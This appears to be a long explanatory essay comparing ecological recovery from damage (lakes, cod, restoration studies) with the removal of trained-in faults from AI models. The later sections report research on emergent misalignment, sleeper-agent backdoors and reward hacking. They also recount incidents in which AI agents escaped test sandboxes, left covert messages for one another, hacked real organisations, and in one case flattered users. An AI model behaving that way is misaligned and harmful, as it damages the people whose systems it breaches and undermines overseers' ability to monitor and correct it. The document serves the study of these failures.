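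The recovery began in 1979, when managers cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1 and started flushing the lake each winter with low-phosphorus water. Phosphorus and algae promptly fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water did not clear. Loose sediment had accumulated, and wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring it up. Without plants, little held it in place. This suspended sediment mattered more than recycled phosphorus, the feedback in the lake equation, so Lake Veluwe seems to have had the kind of curve the equation describes, but for a different reason.

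The lake became fully clear seventeen years after the cut. A run of hard winters in the mid-1980s helped to end the dominance of the cyanobacteria. Stoneworts then recolonised the shallowest parts, and for several years the water above them was clear while the rest of the lake was murky. Between 1993 and 1998 commercial fishing removed about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare each year, and the stock fell from about 120 kilograms per hectare to 40. Stoneworts spread into deeper water, zebra mussels returned and filtered the water, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear. Dredging and record rainfall clouded the lake in 2002, but it cleared again the following year.

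Some of the gap between 0.20 and 0.10 could be due to delayed recovery. Stoneworts spread from a store of reproductive bodies in the sediment, which takes years to build up. Phosphorus had already fallen to about 0.10 by 1985, and nobody held it at an intermediate level, such as 0.15, for two decades to see whether the plants would return. The earliest evidence is also indirect, because Ibelings and colleagues estimated the stoneworts of the early 1960s from counts of the birds that ate them. Both phosphorus figures are concentrations in the water, which the lake itself influences, whereas the driver in the model is the amount flowing in.

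The case for hysteresis is stronger than the two figures alone suggest. The murkiness outlasted the algae by many years, and the researchers could identify the wind, fish and loose sediment that maintained it. The clear patches above the stoneworts had sharp edges and recovered quickly after a storm, as a separate stable state should. But managers changed the phosphorus load, the flushing and the fish while the weather also changed, so nobody can say how far phosphorus alone would have had to fall. Ibelings and colleagues grant that field data cannot formally demonstrate cause and effect, but add that such proof may not matter much to lake managers, who have fared badly when they ignored the possibility of a sudden shift.

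### Northern cod

Reversal works differently in fisheries, because a government can order a cut in fishing, the driver of the decline. In July 1992 Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, which had yielded about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. The government initially announced a two-year closure, but the moratorium lasted until 2024.

For more than a decade the cod stock barely grew. It then increased substantially before stalling again around 2016. This could be hysteresis if predators eat a small stock as fast as it can grow, but there are simpler explanations. Fishing never stopped entirely, because the Canadian government allowed small inshore fisheries during much of the moratorium. Capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, collapsed in the early 1990s and did not return to their former numbers. If the food supply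 shrank, the stock may be unable to return to its old size at any level of fishing, even without a second stable state.

Whether the stock is judged to have recovered depends on the threshold used. In 2023 scientists at Fisheries and Oceans Canada rebuilt their assessment with data going back to 1954 and lowered the threshold below which they class the stock as critical. By the new threshold, the cod had been out of the critical zone since 2016. In June 2024 the government ended the moratorium with a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, and in 2025 it raised the limit to 38,000 tonnes, less than 5 per cent of the 1968 catch. The stock was still in the "cautious" zone, between critical and healthy. After 32 years of greatly reduced fishing, northern cod had partly recovered, but some of the improvement in its official status came from lowering the threshold.

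### Pooled recovery times and permanent loss

Dramatic single cases attract attention, so several teams have pooled large numbers of studies. Holly Jones and Oswald Schmitz (2009), in *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, gathered 240 studies of ecosystems after disturbances such as logging, farming and oil spills. Every measured variable had recovered in 83 of the studies, some had in 90, and none had in 67. Forests took 42 years on average to recover, and communities on the ocean floor took about ten. Jones and Schmitz concluded that most ecosystems can recover from major damage within decades to half a century if people choose to let them. The averages may make recovery look faster than it is, because they leave out systems that have not yet recovered.

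Later reviews were less optimistic. Jones and colleagues returned to the subject in *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (2018), which covered 400 studies. Ecosystems moved towards recovery but seldom recovered fully. On average, active restoration brought no faster or fuller recovery than simply ending the disturbance. People may choose to restore the worst sites, which would make restoration look less effective than it is. The result still undermines the assumption that a degraded system generally needs active restoration to recover.

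David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, measured what ecosystems lose while they recover. Compared with undisturbed ecosystems, recovering ones had yearly deficits of 46 to 51 per cent in the number of organisms and 27 to 33 per cent in species diversity. Even a forest that recovers fully after eighty years has fewer organisms and less diversity during that time, so a longer recovery generally means a greater total loss.

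An extinct species does not return when its habitat recovers. Forest regrew over much of the eastern United States after farmers abandoned their fields. The passenger pigeon, which had lived in the region's forests in enormous flocks, did not return, because hunters had killed the wild birds and the last captive one died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

### The dispute over how common hysteresis is

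*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues, 2020) tests for thresholds using 36 meta-analyses that cover more than 4,600 measured effects of global change. If ecosystems commonly had thresholds, effects should stay small at low pressure and then jump. This pattern was rare. Effects mostly grew steadily as pressure increased, and they also became more variable.

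A sample of ecosystems with thresholds could produce the same result. In the lake equation, the input at which a lake collapses depends on b. Across hundreds of lakes with different values of b, average murkiness would rise gradually with the input even though every lake jumped. Results would also vary more at middling inputs, where some lakes would have collapsed and others not. Scheffer and Carpenter noted in 2003 that local shifts tend to smooth out across a varied landscape, and that statistical tests for distinct groups are weak on the small data sets ecologists usually have. Many experiments are also too short to outlast a long transient.

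This defence explains why thresholds might not show up in pooled data, but it does not show that they exist. Hillebrand and colleagues' finding is still evidence against any general safe limit that managers could apply to a place they have not studied. It is less informative about hysteresis, because the studies mostly measured damage as pressure rose, not recovery as it fell.

Shallow lakes, the standard example of alternative stable states, have faced the same scrutiny. Thomas Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a*, analysed data from about 900 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. Two stable states should have produced two clusters of lakes at the same nutrient level, one with little chlorophyll and one with a lot. When they averaged the data over several years, they found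 a continuous response to nutrients. The result is serious because the theory had seemed most secure in shallow lakes. But chlorophyll data would not detect suspended sediment, which kept Lake Veluwe murky after its chlorophyll had fallen promptly with phosphorus. Paige and colleagues report that other critics attribute the shifts in lakes to transients or outside disturbances, while defenders point to lakes that recovered along a different path after nutrients fell.

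Ecologists disagree about coral reefs in a similar way. On Caribbean reefs, nutrients from the land encouraged seaweeds, but grazing fish kept them down. As fishing reduced the fish, sea urchins took over the grazing. Then a disease struck the crowded urchins, and seaweeds quickly overgrew the reefs. Mumby and colleagues built a model in which grazing keeps a reef in either a coral state or a seaweed state. Critics replied that reefs worldwide had not tipped in this way, and questioned the choice of a curve with hysteresis. Mumby and colleagues answered that experimental proof is hard to obtain because reefs change slowly and are often disturbed. Their reply is reasonable, but it does not show that reefs have hysteresis.

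Satellite data show separate clusters of forest and savanna at intermediate rainfall in the tropics. Fire could explain the clusters, since grass carries flames that kill young trees, while a closed canopy shades out the grass. Critics attribute them to differences between sites. According to Paige and colleagues, however, recent work that includes vegetation's effect on the climate suggests that ecologists may have underestimated how widely both states are possible.

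Neither side has enough evidence to settle the question, so they also argue about which side bears the burden of proof. Scheffer and Carpenter suggest first assuming that an ecosystem has alternative stable states, then trying to disprove this, because a manager who wrongly assumes that pollution is easy to reverse may cause lasting harm. Their reasoning is strongest before the damage occurs, when caution means polluting less. Once a lake is murky, the same assumption can lead a manager to overspend or give up.

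### Restoration in practice

Where feedbacks hold a system in its damaged state, restorers try to weaken them as well as reduce the driver. Sha, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative stable states and ecological restoration*, recommend either disrupting the feedbacks that maintain the damage or strengthening those that favour recovery, and note that restorers still need to identify the recovery threshold correctly. Removing bream from Lake Veluwe weakened a feedback that kept the water murky. In dry regions, seedlings of some trees survive without adult cover only in rare wet years. Scheffer and Carpenter describe the idea of using wet spells, such as those El Niño brings, to tip land back into a vegetated state.

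The severity of the damage should affect the choice of method. Temmink, Delory and colleagues, in *Fostering Peat Moss Feedbacks to Accelerate Peatland Restoration*, argue that restorers should match the feedbacks they use to the state of the degraded site, and they think the same approach would suit salt marshes, seagrass beds and coral reefs. The way a site responds to pressure also affects the budget. A site that responds in proportion, one of the types in The Applied Ecologist's *Explore Before You Restore* (2024), may need only protection, which is usually cheaper than replanting it or changing its animal populations.

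Restored systems can also relapse. Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear and full of plants for six years after managers reduced its fish population, then began to deteriorate. Another restored lake was stable for over thirty years before cyanobacteria blooms returned in 2016. Phosphorus in its bottom water rose from 0.03 to 0.56 milligrams per litre. The model in *Synergistic Effects of Warming and Internal Nutrient Loading* attributes 68 per cent of the extra cyanobacteria from 2016 to 2018 to phosphorus from the sediment, 18 per cent to warming and the rest to their combined effect. A lake can therefore appear recovered for decades while its sediment still holds phosphorus that can drive another collapse.

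### The cases on the five measures

The table applies the five measures to the best-documented cases. The entries for cost are descriptions because no common unit covers the different kinds of cost. The people who corrected the damage to each lake did not depend on the lake to do so. For example, murky water did not stop Dutch officials from cutting phosphorus or hiring fishermen.

| Case | How far the driver must fall | Recovery time | Cost | Remaining loss | Means of correction |
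|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake 226, fertilised 1973–80 | To its old level | A few years | Ending an experiment | None reported in chemistry or mix of algae | Intact |
| Peter Lake, fertilised 2015 | To its old level, before a lasting shift | Short | Constant monitoring | None reported in algae | Intact |
| Lake Veluwe | Phosphorus in the water from above 0.20 to below 0.10 mg per litre, with bream removal as well | 17 years after the main cut | Phosphorus controls, winter flushing, years of fishing | None obvious in the plants and mussels tracked | Intact, though stoneworts needed years to spread |
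| Northern cod | Unknown; 32 years of very low fishing brought partial recovery | More than 30 years and incomplete | About 30,000 people out of work | A smaller stock and lost livelihoods | Intact: some fish survived, and the government could limit catches |
| Passenger pigeon | No reduction is enough | Never, by any existing means | No price buys a recovery | The species | Gone with the last breeding birds |

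## Experiments on removing trained-in faults from AI models

In the yeast experiment, only a sample in another flask could bring back a population that had died out. A saved copy of an AI model can serve the same purpose. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A developer can save the parameters to a file at any time, and loading that file later takes little time and restores the model exactly as it was. A developer who has a copy without the fault therefore has no hysteresis to overcome, although restoring the model does not undo what the faulty version did to anyone in the meantime.

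Hysteresis matters when the developer has to train the fault out because going back to an earlier version of the model would lose too much, when the fault was there from the start, or when nobody noticed it.

### Where saved copies fall short

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text gives a model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of chosen examples to teach a task or a way of behaving. If fine-tuning introduces a fault along with a skill, going back to the copy saved before fine-tuning removes both.

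Reverting to a copy saved earlier in fine-tuning is often enough to remove a fault that fine-tuning caused. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-source models for one such fault and found it consistently in only two, both very large. The models mastered their task before the fault appeared, so in most cases an earlier copy was free of it and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. But customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service may not have access to the earlier copies.

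If a fault comes from pretraining, every saved copy contains it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared versions of a model whose pretraining text differed in how it portrayed AI. All the versions then went through the same training, which included 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. Afterwards, the versions pretrained on favourable portrayals still behaved better than the baseline.

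Training can also introduce a fault that nobody notices. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes one in OLMo 2 7B, an openly available model. After a late stage of ordinary training, the model complied far more often with harmful requests that took a particular form. Nobody had added harmful examples on purpose, and standard safety tests missed the fault because they did not use that form. The copy from the previous stage almost never complied with these requests, but a developer would have had no reason to go back to it.

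### What a fair test would count

A faulty model, unlike some lakes, does not recover if left alone, so the useful comparison is between the training that introduces a fault and the training that removes it.

A fair test would measure the harmful training and the repair in the same units, such as examples, and use the same settings for both. It would look for the smallest amount of training needed to cause the fault and the smallest amount needed to remove it, since using 6,000 harmful examples where 500 would do makes the repair look too easy. It would then repeat the harmful training on the repaired model. If the fault returns faster than it first appeared, the repair has restored the model's behaviour but not its earlier state, much as a lake can look clear while its sediment still holds phosphorus.

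*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) shows how to match the first two steps. For each of three models, it uses 4,100 examples to put the fault in and 4,100 to take it out, with the same settings. The two sets of examples differ only in their answers.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) is the closest analogue of a lake experiment, though it varied a training setting, β, instead of the data. It studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Although both groups ended at the same β, the average logic score was +0.29 in the first and −0.12 in the second, and the first group scored higher in all five pairs of runs. This looks like hysteresis, but the second group also trained for twice as many steps, which could have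 done some of the damage by itself. A third group with 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the two explanations. The experiment also measured lost ability, not misbehaviour.

### Putting misalignment in and taking it out

Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from a model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task could cause misalignment beyond that task, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code for users who had asked for ordinary programming help. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this.

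OpenAI's researchers found the fault easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on secure code. After 35 steps on secure code, or about 120 examples, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. When they used correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, the figure was 0.5 per cent after the same number of steps.

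The repair used a fiftieth as many examples as the damage. That ratio may make the repair look easier than it was, because 6,000 was just the size of the dataset and a smaller one might have caused the same fault. The recovery was also incomplete, as some of a wider set of misbehaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so unrelated good examples seem to have stopped the fault from spreading without fully removing the habit that caused it. The OpenAI researchers caution that their result applies only to this type of misalignment.

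Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, added the missing step of trying to bring the fault back. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the opposite order. Every 25 steps they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers. At first the repair looked easy and lasting. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then stayed well behaved through a second round of risky advice.

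Most of this turned out to be an accident of the data, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the repaired model could go wrong again. Their experiment covers one model, but it shows how easily a superficial difference between two datasets can produce what looks like permanent recovery. It is unclear whether a similar difference helped GPT-4o recover in 35 steps.

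Repeated rounds of harmful and corrective training may have lasting effects on a model. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of harmful training, each followed by corrective training. The corrective training left slightly more unsafe behaviour with each round. The harmful training also became less effective, so the model was becoming harder to change in either direction.

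### The pull of earlier training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning is so easy to undo. It reports that models tend to keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which it calls resistance, and to drift back towards it under later training, which it calls rebound. The more thoroughly a model had learned to behave well, the faster it reverted when researchers trained it the other way, and larger models rebounded more. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the reasoning, which is that pretraining has a much stronger hold on a model's behaviour than later safety training because it uses vastly more data.

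If this is right, rebound should help to remove a fault that entered during fine-tuning, because such a fault is a departure from pretraining, but it would work against the repair of a fault that came from pretraining.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, turned the idea into an equation. Let p be the chance that a model gives a good answer. In a simplified form of their result, each small step of training changes p in proportion to

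p(1 − p) × [D + (1 − p)B − pG]

D is the pull of the training data, which is positive when the data resemble the model's good answers more than its bad ones. G and B measure how narrow the good and bad answers are, from close to 0 when the wording varies a lot to 1 when it never varies. Suppose G and B are both 0.5 and the data are neutral, so D is 0. At p = 0.9 the bracket is −0.4 and behaviour gets worse, while at p = 0.1 it is +0.4 and behaviour improves. If the good answers are narrower, with G at 0.8, the bracket at p = 0.9 falls to −0.67 and good behaviour declines faster. Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on safety data whose wording varied to different degrees, and the models trained on the least varied data lost their safety fastest.

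In a lake with two stable states, by contrast, a small disturbance to clear water dies away. If D, G and B stay fixed, the model equation has only one resting point for any given training data, like the reversible lake with b = 0.7. History matters because training also changes D, G and B.

They ran the full sequence needed for a fair test on three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B), training a behaviour in, training it out, and training it in again. The behaviour was quick to remove however long the first stage had lasted, and a few steps of benign training removed most of the emergent misalignment. The third stage started from copies whose scores had returned to roughly their original level, so a behavioural test would have found little sign of the earlier training. Yet the longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behaviour returned. This held for safety training,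 emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews.

This is the best evidence that a repaired model differs from one that never had the fault, but Huang and colleagues could not directly measure the terms of their equation in models this large. The experiments are therefore consistent with the theory but do not confirm its mechanism. The researchers also say their framework applies to fine-tuning on limited data and may not hold at industrial scale.

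The studies by Huang and colleagues and Rao and colleagues come closest to the standard, since both trained a fault into a model, removed it and tried to bring it back while tracking the training steps. Zhang and colleagues repeated the cycle but did not search for the smallest amounts of training needed in the later rounds. OpenAI's experiment measured the training needed to cause the fault and to repair it, but did not try to bring it back. None of the studies describes a model that stayed misaligned however much corrective training it received. Their results are closer to the behavior of a lake that clears quickly but then needs less phosphorus to turn murky again.

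### Hidden faults

All these results depend on how the researchers tested the model. If a fault appears only in circumstances that the test leaves out, its measured rate can fall to zero while the fault remains.

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive all of this training, and training against deliberately provoked bad behaviour sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger. A model that passes its tests may therefore still have the fault. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that if safety training fails on a fault that researchers know about, it is even less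 likely to remove one that arose by itself. That does not follow, because Hubinger's team built the fault to stay dormant during ordinary use, and an accidental fault may be much easier for training to reach.

Accidental faults can also remain hidden after further training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, as in the original experiment, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. When the same questions came with instructions that made them look like a coding task, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without those instructions, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

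That is only one answer in about 240, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions, so the corrective training had largely worked. But the result changes the estimate of how much repair the model needed. OpenAI's GPT-4o recovered after about 120 examples when tested on standard questions, but even 10,000 were not enough when the questions resembled the original training.

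Mixing good examples in with the harmful ones hid much more of the misalignment than training on the good ones afterwards. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest were benign, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions but to 22.3 per cent of those that looked like coding tasks. In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

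Anthropic found the same pattern in training much closer to that of a commercial product. Its 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examined reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores answers, for example by passing a coding test without solving the problem. Reward hacking led to broader misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues write that the model in this study was still misaligned in some contexts after further training on human preferences. Telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed greatly reduced the misalignment. Anthropic has used this method, called inoculation prompting, in training its own models.

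Inoculation prompting can also leave a fault behind. Dubiński and colleagues tested it by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. Repeating the training instruction later brought back misaligned answers, at a rate of 21.6 per cent when another model had written the wrong answers and 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 had. They say that their experiments were small and artificial, and that these methods may still be worth using because they lower the overall rate of misbehaviour.

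*BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified internal features linked to emergent misalignment and penalised changes in them during fine-tuning. This prevented the misalignment during one pass through the data, but it returned with longer training. The researchers' tests suggest that the chosen features did not cover every internal mechanism that can produce the misbehaviour.

### Looking for what remains

Since behaviour can mislead, researchers have looked for other signs of a hidden fault. OpenAI's team found that a feature inside GPT-4o, which they called the "toxic persona", was more active in misaligned models. When only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, its activity had already risen substantially, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems but scored zero on the same test. A developer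 could use such a feature to check a repair, provided it tracks the fault in question.

Another method uses the speed of relearning that Huang and colleagues observed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) studied five models that each misbehaved only in narrow circumstances, for instance by avoiding shutdown or leaving out risks. It trained each model to show its fault openly, changing only a small share of its parameters. All five learned the open behaviour faster than matching models without the fault.

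This test needs a clean model for comparison. If the fault entered during fine-tuning, an earlier saved copy could be used, so saved copies may be useful even to a developer who does not want to revert to one. A fault from pretraining would leave no clean copy.

Two models with matching scores can respond differently to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) pretrained two versions of a small model on about 49 billion tokens (word fragments), identical except for the last 500 million. One version finished on ordinary web text and the other on safety material. After identical fine-tuning, they matched on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. Further identical training then reduced their refusals by different amounts. A developer who judged a repaired model only by such scores could not predict how it would respond to its next update.

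### Automated repair

Repair may quickly become easier if AI systems can do the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten common failures, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, running each for about 30 minutes on a single graphics chip and building on one another's results.

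They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closed half the gap. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once and multiplied the results, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods developed on only one did not carry over to others.

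For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models also improved on almost every failure in longer conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers covered. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

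The models already had these failures, so the experiment is relevant to cases where no clean copy exists. The results are encouraging about how much effort repair takes. But benchmarks and provoking conversations measure behaviour, and a model could improve on both and still relapse quickly under further training.

Repair can also create new faults. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of good behaviour in one setting and tested them in another where the same behaviour was wrong. Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent, depending on the model. Every training example was appropriate in its own setting, so checking the examples individually would not have prevented this. In a further experiment on two larger models, Chen and colleagues reduced the risk of new faults by requiring the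 agents to improve all ten failures together, but this protects only against those ten.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research may make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if they do not sabotage their work. Developers would then be confident in a model that was still misaligned. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, since a benchmark leaves less to judgement. They also monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent in which they caught an agent cheating, for instance by building training data that imitated the test. Faults that appear only in untested circumstances are harder to benchmark, because someone has to think of the circumstances first.

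## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and what could be undone

The laboratory experiments measured how much training it takes to repair a model. When a faulty model is already in use, or gets out of a test, people also have to deal with what it has done. Developers have published enough about several such incidents to compare how long people took to notice, what they could reverse and what stayed lost.

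### An update withdrawn within a week

The simplest case is the over-flattering update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night its staff softened the behaviour by changing the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The fault lasted about five days from first release to full withdrawal.

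OpenAI might have avoided the incident altogether. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollback removed the flattery, but it also removed changes in the same update that were supposed to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they tipped the model into flattery. If so, there may have been no single bad change to remove.

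Nobody can undo the conversations people had with GPT‑4o before the rollback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the rollback. If one in 100,000 of them did something harmful with the model's encouragement, that would be 5,000 people. The true number could be far lower or higher, and outsiders can't count them because the conversations are private.

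### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident involved AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to have no internet access, but between 9 and 13 July agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of answers to their test.

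OpenAI had missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on shared software and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to one of the tests, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared software. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. This also erased the agents' message board, whose significance the people leading the response did not yet understand.

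The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had built a new message board. This looks a little like hysteresis. OpenAI had restored the software to a clean condition, but the model had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and messages of this kind had become more common over a training run that contributed to it. Once the model had learned to leave such messages, a clean server may no longer have been enough to prevent them. Another possible explanation is that the model was highly capable and the tasks were extremely hard. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks might have looked for help whatever their training history.

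Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and begun replacing passwords and keys. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. Its staff had connected the two events by the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

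Containment at OpenAI was quick at first. In the early hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It kept the model's files in restricted storage.

The clean-up also had to deal with what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found stored keys from the previous weeks and used them to regain administrator access. Similarly, the phosphorus that one collapse deposits in a lake's sediment makes the next collapse easier.

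Hugging Face could reverse some of the theft by cancelling the stolen credentials, which would make the agents' copies useless. It couldn't reverse the loss of information, because the agents had downloaded four of its private code repositories and copied some private data into a public dataset, where other people could have seen it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. The permanent loss was therefore small.

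Safety filters blocked one means of correction when Hugging Face needed it. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, ran it on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

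### Breaches that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, one of Anthropic's Claude models had been told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems. These break-ins occurred in six runs, or about one in 23,500.

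The earliest incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had detected anything.

How much could be reversed varied from case to case. In the most serious, a model obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Removing the package prevented new installations but did not help the 15 systems that had already run it. In the remaining case, a model that had scanned about 9,000 targets broke into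 one company's application and stopped on its own once it concluded that the target was real.

The clean-up was still under way when Anthropic published its account on 30 July. Six weeks later, Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

The Australian government took even longer to learn of a breach. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until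 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and the public on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

There was little to reverse. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in. The agent had read parts of internal program files and written a small test file on the server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining about the late notice. He said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

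People began to repair the damage within hours or days of learning about it, except in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling the agency. OpenAI took three days to learn of the damage from the GPT-4o update, ten days with Hugging Face and up to 54 days with Medicare. Anthropic took about three months to learn of its earliest incidents. Copying a file does not change it, so the copying is harder to notice than a lake turning murky. The five measures of a failure do not include the time before anyone notices, though it affects how much damage builds up.

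Better monitoring would shorten the delay. OpenAI already used software that reads models' written reasoning and flags worrying behaviour, but did not run it on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

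### Publishing a model's weights

A developer can also do something irreversible on purpose by publishing a model's parameters, also called its weights, for anyone to download. The developer can then no longer withdraw the model from every user at once, as OpenAI could with the faulty GPT-4o because it kept the weights on its own computers. "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back," a commentator named Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute after the GPT-4o episode.

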